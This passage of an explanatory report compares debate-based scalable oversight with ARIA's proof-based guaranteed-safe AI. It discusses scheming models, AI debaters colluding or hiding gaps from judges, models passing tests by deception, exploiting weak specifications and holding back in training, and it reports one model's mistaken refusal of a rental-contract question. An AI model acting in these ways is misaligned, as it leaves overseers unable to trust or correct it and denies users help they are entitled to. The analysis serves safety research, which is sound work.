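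In May 2026 Ammann added that an early international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple attributes this to a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on foreign machines for making the most advanced chips, which Reuters reported at the end of 2025. He thinks the project rules out an agreement to slow down even if it fails, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will succeed. Some companies and governments might now prefer a race even if they were sure everyone else would slow down.

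Irving is less pessimistic about an agreement. He thinks fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they all agreed. Dalrymple accepts that a frightening enough accident could change minds. The difficulty of reaching an agreement counts against a plan that needed nearly everyone to take part, but Dalrymple still considers the containment itself technically feasible.

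So none of ARIA's three reasons shows that guaranteed-safe AI can't work. The shortage of time is a more serious problem for its most ambitious form. In July 2026 ARIA's work on world models was still almost entirely theory, and its theorists were finishing a document hundreds of pages long. Dalrymple imagines that many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists would then use AI to help them check a formal version of what science knows about the systems people depend on. If 100,000 scientists each spent a month on this, that would be more than 8,000 person-years of work. Nobody has begun to organise such an effort, and it would be hard to complete before 2029. Proofs about software can go ahead without this effort.

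### What AI can prove

ARIA was right that AI would learn to write proofs without the agency's help. Ammann cites a *Nature* paper from November 2025 in which Hubert and others trained a system by reinforcement learning to write formal proofs at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs about working software. Anthropic and Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 software libraries, and the AI agents in Philipp's project wrote every proof behind its certified solver.

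Claude's proofs came to 180 million lines, hundreds of times the length of the original proof that seL4's code is correct. AI systems may write longer proofs than people do, and the full correctness of an operating-system kernel is much harder to prove than many security properties, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude did hundreds of times as much work. But writing proofs is no longer the obstacle it was when ARIA designed its programme.

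AI has also begun to settle open questions in mathematics. Resolution gives the example of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and in 2026 AI showed that he was wrong. Unlike the proofs about software, this was a result mathematicians had wanted for decades.

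In all these cases somebody had already stated what to prove. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and in June 2026 it judged that AI was not yet as good at this as the best human researchers. Guaranteed-safe AI has the same difficulty with its specification and world model.

Suppose verifying a hospital's new control system takes eight months to find the proofs and two months for doctors and engineers to agree on the specification. If AI finds the proofs 100 times faster, the total falls from ten months to a little over two. Another 100-fold speedup saves only about two more days. AI can draft the specification too, but the doctors still have to read it and decide whether it describes what they want.

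### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Resolution also relies on AI's skill at proof. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiment because a computer can check a proof, which gives an AI a clear signal to learn from. Resolution says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Researchers can also use theory to choose which experiments to run, and experiments to find where a theory fails.

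Irving also hopes that the mathematics is fairly shallow. Few people have worked on the theory of alignment, so the right definitions might yield results in six months or a year. If the subject needed decades of deep theory, even very fast AI might not be enough. The shortage of time is one reason for putting several research groups in the same building, since separate organisations that exchanged ideas every six months would manage only six exchanges in three years.

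Bowkis and colleagues are much more worried about automation, although their co-authors include Irving and Pfau. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment of a dangerous model, even if none of the systems is trying to deceive anyone.

Part of the danger is that combining the evidence from several papers can give a badly wrong assessment, even if each paper reports its own uncertainty carefully and honestly. Suppose that researchers start out 50% confident that a new model is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Ten AI-written papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave,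 an error in that theory could make them all wrong. In the worst case, the ten papers provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is still 33%.

Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a bigger problem when AI does the research than when humans do. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers won't think to look for some of these mistakes. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

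In most sciences, later experiments expose errors of this kind. Irving explains why alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this. Suppose companies fail one time in five at making a new model capable, and just as often at making it safe. They notice when a model isn't capable and train another, but they may find out that a superintelligent model is unsafe only when it acts against them, and by then they may be unable to correct the mistake.

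Theory avoids some of these problems. A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, however many papers the AI writes. Formal checking can also expose a bad definition, as Lean helped to do for prover-estimator debate. But it can't establish that the assumptions describe how a real model learns, or rule out that ten theorems share the same unrealistic assumption. Resolution accepts that its proofs will cover simplified cases and will always need experiments alongside them.

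The theory of debate still needs much work besides proofs. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) argues that research has concentrated on what a judge could verify and has ignored how a model would learn to give the right answers. AI may be able to prove theorems about this learning problem quickly once someone has defined it well, but people are still working on the definition.

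Experiments can be automated too when success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI researchers on ten known kinds of misbehaviour and compared them with 28 people who had each published on the relevant problem. The AI researchers were able to reduce such failures. But the paper warns that the reductions may not last through further training of the same model, and that the result may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Deciding whether a superintelligent system is safe is research of that kind.

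Debate can't yet fill this gap. In a debate, the claim breaks down into steps that together imply it, so one false step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no debate rules that properly handle errors the findings share. They suggest developing such rules and testing them on questions that experts can answer and the judges can't, or on finished research projects too recent for the model to have seen. Until somebody does this, the AI researcher in the debate safety case could do many useful tasks, but the company couldn't rely on debate to check the AI's verdict on its successor.

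### Which AI companies use debate

Google DeepMind has the clearest public plan to use debate. Shah and colleagues include it under *amplified oversight*, their name for scalable oversight. They want human feedback to be as good as it would be if the person knew all the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to think about them. Debate is their standard example of how to approach this goal.

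Shah and colleagues favoured methods that a company could add quickly to its existing model training, because powerful AI might arrive soon. They thought methods with stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready in time, and mentioned formal methods only as a longer-term investment. Google DeepMind's main plan therefore includes debate but not proof. They called the whole plan a research agenda, though, so it doesn't commit the company to training its products with debate.

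The company has continued the research. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one of its models by debate, but only as an experiment on mathematics problems. They next want to try fuzzy tasks and test whether debate reduces deception as well as wrong answers. If companies come to use each generation of models to judge the next, an obvious addition would be a second AI that points out what the judge has missed.

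Other companies use related methods. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI trained models to find bugs in AI-written code, and human reviewers caught more bugs with the models' help. In both methods an AI criticises an answer, but neither has two AIs compete to persuade a judge. Irving believes that companies have trained models on AI critiques since about 2024, though he wasn't working at one during that time. None of this shows that any company trains its released models by debate.

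Irving describes the strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mix of training a good character, some kind of scalable oversight, and close monitoring. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. In his view, the companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them for so long.

Developers may also see little need yet for anything more elaborate than basic oversight methods. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than expected, and that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Developers have little reason to pay for debate while the basic methods keep working, but they may have little time to switch if those methods fail only when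 models exceed human ability.

Choosing a task on which to try debate is also difficult. Shah and colleagues point out that ordinary human feedback works well enough on simple tasks, while current models may not learn anything from debating very complex ones. A company will see the benefit of debate only on tasks in between. Those tasks will change with each generation of models, so a company that tried debate and gained nothing might need to try again a year later.

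### The case for relying on good behaviour to generalise

Some researchers think neither programme is essential, because they expect good behaviour in today's models to carry over to stronger ones. Irving says Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already arguing this when they both worked at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei's idea was to train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then make it larger. The forum post *Alignment will happen by default* argues that current models' written reasoning is largely honest and that this contradicts older, gloomier predictions.

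Dalrymple, who designed a programme to contain AI that nobody could trust, now largely agrees. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* describes his view while he was still running that programme, which was that some models were already good enough that they would probably get better rather than worse if they reflected on themselves and improved. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%.

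His argument starts from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to express admiration for dictators. This suggests that models represent good and bad behaviour as something like a single scale, so that training on one kind of bad behaviour makes the others more likely. Irving says OpenAI has found the same effect in the other direction when training on good behaviour. Dalrymple adds that models start out slightly good because most human writing is, and that companies have a commercial reason to keep them that way, since customers don't want a model that lies to them.

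The experiments are evidence that traits go together, but not that they will stay together after much more training. Dalrymple's confidence also comes from long conversations with new models about ethics, and he admits he can't pass this evidence on to anyone else. A model that had only learned what thoughtful people like to hear might do just as well in those conversations.

Irving's main reply is that all the evidence comes from models that people can still supervise. Something may change when models pass human ability, and there are no data yet on models that have. He also recalls a failure of generalisation in Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had taught it to answer factual questions without racist remarks, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

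Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, and better models should generalise better. Irving accepts this but doesn't think anyone should depend on that improvement. In 2026 he asked Anthropic's Fable about his rental contract, and it refused to help because it misclassified the question as something like a cyberattack. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that even a leading model could badly misapply a learned rule.

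Bowkis and colleagues also argue that researchers can't tell whether good behaviour has carried over to a new task unless they can recognise good behaviour on that task. They can do this with ordinary writing, where models have improved a lot. With research that people are bad at judging, they might wrongly conclude that good behaviour has carried over.

Dalrymple's interviewer also raised the worry that a mostly good model might still turn on its user once in a thousand long tasks. Dalrymple answered that many AIs should work together and vote. Suppose that 20 AIs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on any day. If they fail independently, a majority will practically never misbehave on the same day. But if they all share a hidden flaw that makes them misbehave on the same days, voting gives no protection, and the chance of at least one such day in a year is about 30%. Dalrymple would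 therefore give the AIs different instructions and preferably use different underlying models, but nobody knows how different they would have to be.

Dalrymple expects some models to be dangerous even if he is right about most of them. He still wants proof tools, so that well-behaved AIs can show one another that their work is sound and cooperate against the dangerous ones. Good generalisation would weaken the case for debate more than the case for verified software, because debate aims to make a developer's own model honest, while verified software also protects people from models that somebody else trained badly.

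His new view conflicts with one of his earlier arguments for proof. In November 2025 he recommended using proof checkers to provide training feedback that is hard for AI to cheat. By July 2026 he was advising companies not to train models on automatically checked results at all, because a model that learns to pass tests by deception may become more deceptive in general. A proof checker might avoid this problem, but a model could still learn to exploit a weak specification.

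Irving doesn't dismiss generalisation either. Resolution's research areas include how a model's traits go together and how training changes them. His best guess is that a solution will combine this work with scalable oversight and a better theory of learning. He disagrees with the optimists mainly about whether companies should rely on generalisation before anyone understands it.

### What each method would cost a developer

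Debate makes training slower and more complicated. To keep the two players stable, Kenton and colleagues reduced the *learning rate*, which controls how much a model changes at each step, to a quarter of its normal value. Only half of each batch of examples trained Alice to solve problems, because the other half trained Bob to criticise. Both players were copies of one model, so what Bob learned could interfere with what Alice learned. Using separate models would avoid this but double the memory needed.

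Kenton and colleagues tried two alternatives that need fewer resources than debate. In one, the judge saw two solutions side by side. In the other, Alice had to set out her solution in short numbered steps. Both gave worse results than ordinary training with an AI judge. Debate may therefore be worth the extra resources for a developer on tasks where ordinary training would teach the model to fool its judge.

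Guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require a company to change how it trains its models. Its main drawbacks are the time people must spend writing and checking specifications, and the loss of every use that nobody can specify. Dalrymple's strictest version accepts only tasks with a single correct answer. To get a design for a protective mask, for instance, engineers would state the cost, weight and filtering they wanted. They would then add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules they didn't otherwise care about, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design was left.

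Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind produce 5% to 12% of GDP, a figure nobody could give when a commenter asked Ammann for one. But Dalrymple didn't explain how he reached it, so it is little more than an informed guess. Even the top of the range leaves out 88% of GDP. Developers could cover more if they accepted tasks with several correct answers, as ARIA's cybersecurity projects do.

| | Debate | Guaranteed-safe AI |
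|---|---|---|
| Training | Slower, more complicated and possibly with twice the memory | No change needed |
| Use | Little extra if debates stop after training; much more if they continue, as in the safety case | A proof and a check for each output or product |
| People's time | Judging debates, or checking a model that judges them | Writing and auditing specifications and world models for each field |
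| What the developer gives up | Speed, and perhaps some ability | Any task that nobody can specify |
| Who has to adopt it | The company that trains the model | Anyone who buys or builds the system that needs protection |

A company can therefore adopt debate without asking its customers to change anything, which makes debate easier to add to a general-purpose chatbot. Customers can't add debate to the training of a model they buy, but they often decide whether to use proof. Anthropic's work with Theorem shows that an AI company will spend effort on proofs about other people's software, but it isn't evidence that the company would put its own models behind a gatekeeper.

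Irving warns that the alignment methods that work may be 2 to 10 times slower than those that don't. At that rate, a training run that now takes three months would take between six months and two and a half years. He thinks companies might accept the delay during a temporary pause, and that even a little pressure from governments could be enough to persuade them. Without that pressure, a company that chose a slower method would risk falling behind rivals that chose a faster one.

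## Whether the two approaches compete or fit together

A funder who can't tell whether debate or proof will work can pay for both. Resolution's founders argue for spreading research effort in roughly this way. At its launch, Resolution knew of no approach to aligning superintelligence that was highly likely to succeed alone, so it planned to pursue several in parallel. Its research areas include debate but not the kind of proof that ARIA funds, so the founders aren't directly addressing the choice between the two programmes, though most of their reasons apply to it.

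### Reasons to spread the effort

Partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. Resolution gives the example of research on heuristic arguments, which has produced conjectures in complexity theory that people from other parts of that field may be able to settle. A team that runs into an obstacle can also warn colleagues who have not noticed it.

Proof could likewise fill a gap in debate. The safety case for debate works only if each decision by the AI can do little harm. ARIA is already funding verified software that confines an AI agent, which would reduce the most harm a bad decision can do. Both parts of the safety case's formula for total loss are proportional to that maximum harm, so if better confinement cut it to a tenth, the limit on total loss would also fall to a tenth, without any improvement in debate itself.

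Another reason is diminishing returns. Irving told 80,000 Hours that extra computing usually achieves less and less in any one area, so an organisation would need to be very confident in a single approach before depriving the others of it. He doesn't expect organisations to be that confident in time, since people may still be arguing about how close superintelligence is a week before somebody trains it.

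A simple model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a funder can pay for 20 teams, each approach has a 50% chance of being workable, and each team on a workable approach has a 10% chance of making it succeed.

| How the funder divides the teams | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|
| All 20 on one approach | 44% |
| Ten on each, if the approaches are workable or not for unrelated reasons | 55% |
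| Ten on each, if either both are workable or neither is | 44% |

Putting all the teams on one approach can't raise the chance of success above 50%, however many teams there are. Splitting them helps only if the two approaches can fail for different reasons. But if an approach needed at least 12 teams to make progress, an even split would achieve nothing. Irving thinks a few people can be enough for some areas, which would make this less of a problem.

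Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar point about safety methods used together. If ten methods each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all ten will fail together once in 10 billion times. If they all fail under the same conditions, they will fail together one time in ten, and nine of the methods add nothing. A method that fails fairly often can therefore be more valuable than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions from the other methods.

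Dung and Mai compared seven methods to see which conditions might make each one fail. Of the seven, Scientist AI is the most closely related to guaranteed-safe AI, which they did not assess as a whole.

| Condition | Debate | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept extra cost or weaker performance | Unclear | Vulnerable |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Vulnerable | Unclear |
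| Models learn to fake good behaviour early in training | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Vulnerable | Unclear |
| Training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to others | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |

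No condition clearly defeats both, which supports spreading the effort. But Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and one of their ratings looks generous. They consider debate safe from early deception because of theorems that an honest debater can win, but those theorems don't show that training will produce an honest debater. People misunderstanding the danger could defeat both programmes, but this condition isn't on their list. They come close to it in a footnote, warning that a mathematical guarantee may allow a catastrophe if the formal definition of safety is too narrow.

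### What each guarantee covers

Resolution and ARIA both want mathematical guarantees, but about different things. Resolution wants theorems about training, which would state that, with enough time and data, a method such as debate reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Researchers have proved such results for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't aim to do so. Instead, it plans to assume that training behaves well in certain ways, prove the theorem under those assumptions, and then make real training meet them as closely as possible.

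The distance may be large. Training a model is a bit like walking downhill in fog, where height represents the model's error. If the land is one smooth bowl, or *convex*, mathematicians can prove that the walker reaches the bottom. For a modern neural network, the land has many hollows, and the walker may stop in one where the error is higher than it could be. In a talk, Pfau said researchers were still "pretty far" from training methods that come with evidence that a model has not settled in a hollow where it is holding back.

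ARIA wants to prove a limit on the probability that a particular system causes harm, as calculated with a world model. The proof doesn't depend on how the system was trained, so bad training can't invalidate it, but an inaccurate world model can.

A guarantee about average accuracy also differs from a guarantee about each answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student who asks an AI an algebra question. The student knows that the AI gets 90% of such questions right, but can't tell from that whether this answer is right. They therefore propose *self-proving models*, which have to prove to a fixed checking program that every answer they give is correct.

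Suppose a model outputs the claim that 21 is the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462, along with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. By the equation, any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, so no number larger than 21 divides both.

Some checkers rely on chance and occasionally accept a wrong answer. If a checker does so at most 1% of the time, and a model convinces it on 95% of questions, the model is right on at least 94% of questions. On any single question, a wrong answer has at most a 1% chance of passing, even if a very powerful model is trying to deceive the checker. This guarantee is more useful to the student than the average.

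Amit and colleagues also assume a convex landscape when they prove that one of their training methods works, so they have the same difficulty as Resolution. The consequences are much milder for them, because a self-proving model that is badly trained fails its checks more often and is less useful. With debate, bad training may let a debater win with false answers, and the theorem about training no longer protects against this.

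The advantage of a theorem about training is that it could cover a general-purpose model on questions nobody has formalised, whereas self-proving models and ARIA's certificates need an exact statement to check.

### Common roots

Both kinds of guarantee draw on *interactive proofs*, introduced in 1985, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. If the question is purely mathematical, one prover can convince the verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. The verifier turns the question into algebra and tests it at random values, including some that don't correspond to any ordinary question.

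The method for checking a single prover doesn't work with human judgement. A company can ask a lawyer whether a clause is clear, but it can't write the lawyer's judgement as an equation and calculate its value at 17. With two competing provers, ordinary questions are enough. Whether to use one AI or two therefore depends largely on whether people can write the question as mathematics.

*How to Avoid Debate* makes the division less sharp. It shows that one prover can be enough even when a calculation relies on human judgement, as long as the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it would still hold if a small share of the judgements were wrong. Suppose a conclusion relies on 1,000 judgements and would hold despite any 50 errors. The AI first commits to all 1,000 answers, so it can't change them later. To support a false conclusion, it has to falsify more than 50 of them. A checker who picks 90 of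 the questions at random and asks people to answer them will catch at least one lie about 99% of the time. An interactive proof covers the rest of the calculation. With a million judgements and the same 5% tolerance, 90 checks would still be enough.

No such method can cover every calculation, because if a single wrong judgement could overturn the conclusion, the checker would have to examine every judgement. Two debaters still have an advantage in those cases, provided that the honest one can find the error. When the conclusion is robust, the second debater may be unnecessary, so the two lines of theory compete there.

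Other work belongs to both fields. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies systems in which the verifier can learn too, and describes them as both formal verification for machine learning and machine learning for formal verification. *iSMC* (2026) uses interactive proofs to certify the results of a model checker, a tool that checks whether a system can reach a bad state. UK AISI asks whether results about proofs with several provers could improve the rules of debate. The reading list in Ammann's plan for ARIA includes the work on self-proving models, and Goldwasser, who co-wrote that work, advises AISI's Alignment Project.

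Debate theorists also use proof checkers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean version of a main theorem from their 2023 paper. The theorem is about debates in which human judgement varies from person to person.

Some people have had roles in both programmes. Bengio, one of the Alignment Project's advisers, became scientific director of Safeguarded AI in August 2024, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). It is unclear whether he still held that post in late 2026. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the Alignment Project, Ammann said rigorous alignment work would complement ARIA's programme.

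The overlap has since become part of ARIA's plans. Ammann lists scalable oversight among the goals of the tooling area. The aim is for people to keep a real understanding of research that moves far faster than they are used to, with tools that direct their attention and let them trace how each choice was made. Ammann doesn't propose debate for this, but debate could help.

### One controller, two checks

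Suppose an AI writes software to control the two floodgates of a dam. In a severe flood, water will flow over the top if neither gate opens. The specification allows this to happen in at most 1 severe flood in 5,000. According to the world model, each gate has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to open, so both should fail about 1 time in 10,000. The AI submits a certificate that the software meets the limit, and a small trusted program accepts it.

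That proof needs no debate, but it is still unclear whether the specification and the world model are good enough. The dam's engineers can have two debaters, Alice and Bob, debate this. Alice argues that both are good enough, and Bob earns a reward if he shows the engineers a serious gap.

| Bob's objection | How the engineers check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both gates use one power supply, which fails in 1 severe flood in 500 | They look at the wiring diagram and the supply's records | The true risk is about 1 in 480, so they install a second supply |
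| The software may open both gates fully within a minute, which could drown people downstream | They calculate how fast the river would rise | They add a limit to the specification, and the AI has to write new software |
| The model may leave out something that nobody has thought of | They can't | Bob loses |

With separate supplies, the risk falls to about 1 in 7,000, and the AI can submit a new certificate. The original proof was valid, but it relied on a model in which the gates failed independently. Bob's last objection may also be true, but a judge who accepted it would have to reject every model.

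This use of debate suits current AI systems fairly well because Bob's first two objections each make one targeted criticism, the kind that has helped most in experiments. A debate about adequacy could still run into obfuscated arguments if the danger depended on a combination of hundreds of small assumptions.

The gain could be large if Bob is good at finding gaps. If a proof limits the risk to 1 in 1,000 but there is a 5% chance that the world model is wrong, the overall limit is about 5%. If debate led the engineers to fix four out of five serious errors, that limit would fall to about 1.1%. Developers could roughly estimate Bob's ability by removing a known hazard, such as the shared power supply, from a sound model and counting how often he noticed. This test would probably overestimate his ability, because the errors that experts overlook are likely to be harder to find.

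### Failures common to both

The dam's engineers both approve the world model and judge the debate, so one mistaken belief could make both checks fail. Suppose they estimated severe floods from 80 years of river records, but loggers have since cleared the forest upstream and rain now reaches the river faster. The engineers trust the records, so they put the old estimate into the model and reject Bob's objection to it. Alice then wins the debate and the certificate is valid, even though the dam is unsafe.

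Interactive proofs don't solve this problem, because the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points this out and studies reviewers who make mistakes. Earlier work by the same authors assumed an ideal reviewer and independent rounds of questioning. Engineers who share a belief about a river are not independent, so asking them again won't help much. The dam's owner could bring in hydrologists who had no part in writing the model, or measure the river again. Either would make the two checks less likely to fail together, but the owner would have to pay for it on top of the proof and the debate.

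A misaligned AI could also weaken both checks. The same model might draft the world model, write the software and play both debaters. It couldn't get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could leave a gap in the world model and then, as Bob, not mention it. Training should discourage this because Bob would lose a reward by keeping quiet, but Dung and Mai still call collusion a clear weakness of debate. Models from different developers might be less likely to collude, especially if one had no part in drafting the world model.

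Ammann concedes that ARIA's gains from AI agents depend on how well aligned the agents are, so ARIA has a direct interest in the success of alignment research, including debate. This dependence also limits how well proof can serve as insurance. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some safety methods in reserve in case conditions change, and verified software could only partly fill that role. If alignment methods stopped working, the checker would still reject false proofs, and software already verified would keep its guarantees. But people would get less help from AI agents with new specifications and world models when they needed it most.

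### Who would do the work

While experienced alignment researchers are scarce, funders can't support many lines of work at once. An expert in interactive proofs might be able to improve the rules of debate, design checks for a single prover or work on certificates, but can't do all three in the same year.

The programmes compete for only some of the same people, because many of ARIA's theorists work on category theory, while Resolution mainly wants specialists in complexity, learning and game theory. By May 2026, ARIA had also committed all the money for its tooling area, and only its applications area still had funds to allocate. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, when Resolution will probably still be hiring. Some of ARIA's theorists could move to Resolution then, but they would need time to learn a new subject, and on Irving's forecast there may be little time left.

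The trade-off is smallest for research that both programmes can use. The single-prover checks in *How to Avoid Debate* and debate's best defence against obfuscated arguments both require conclusions that survive small errors, so a method for making fragile arguments sturdier would help with both. Engineers could also use it on the informal arguments that support a world model, such as the case for trusting 80 years of river records.
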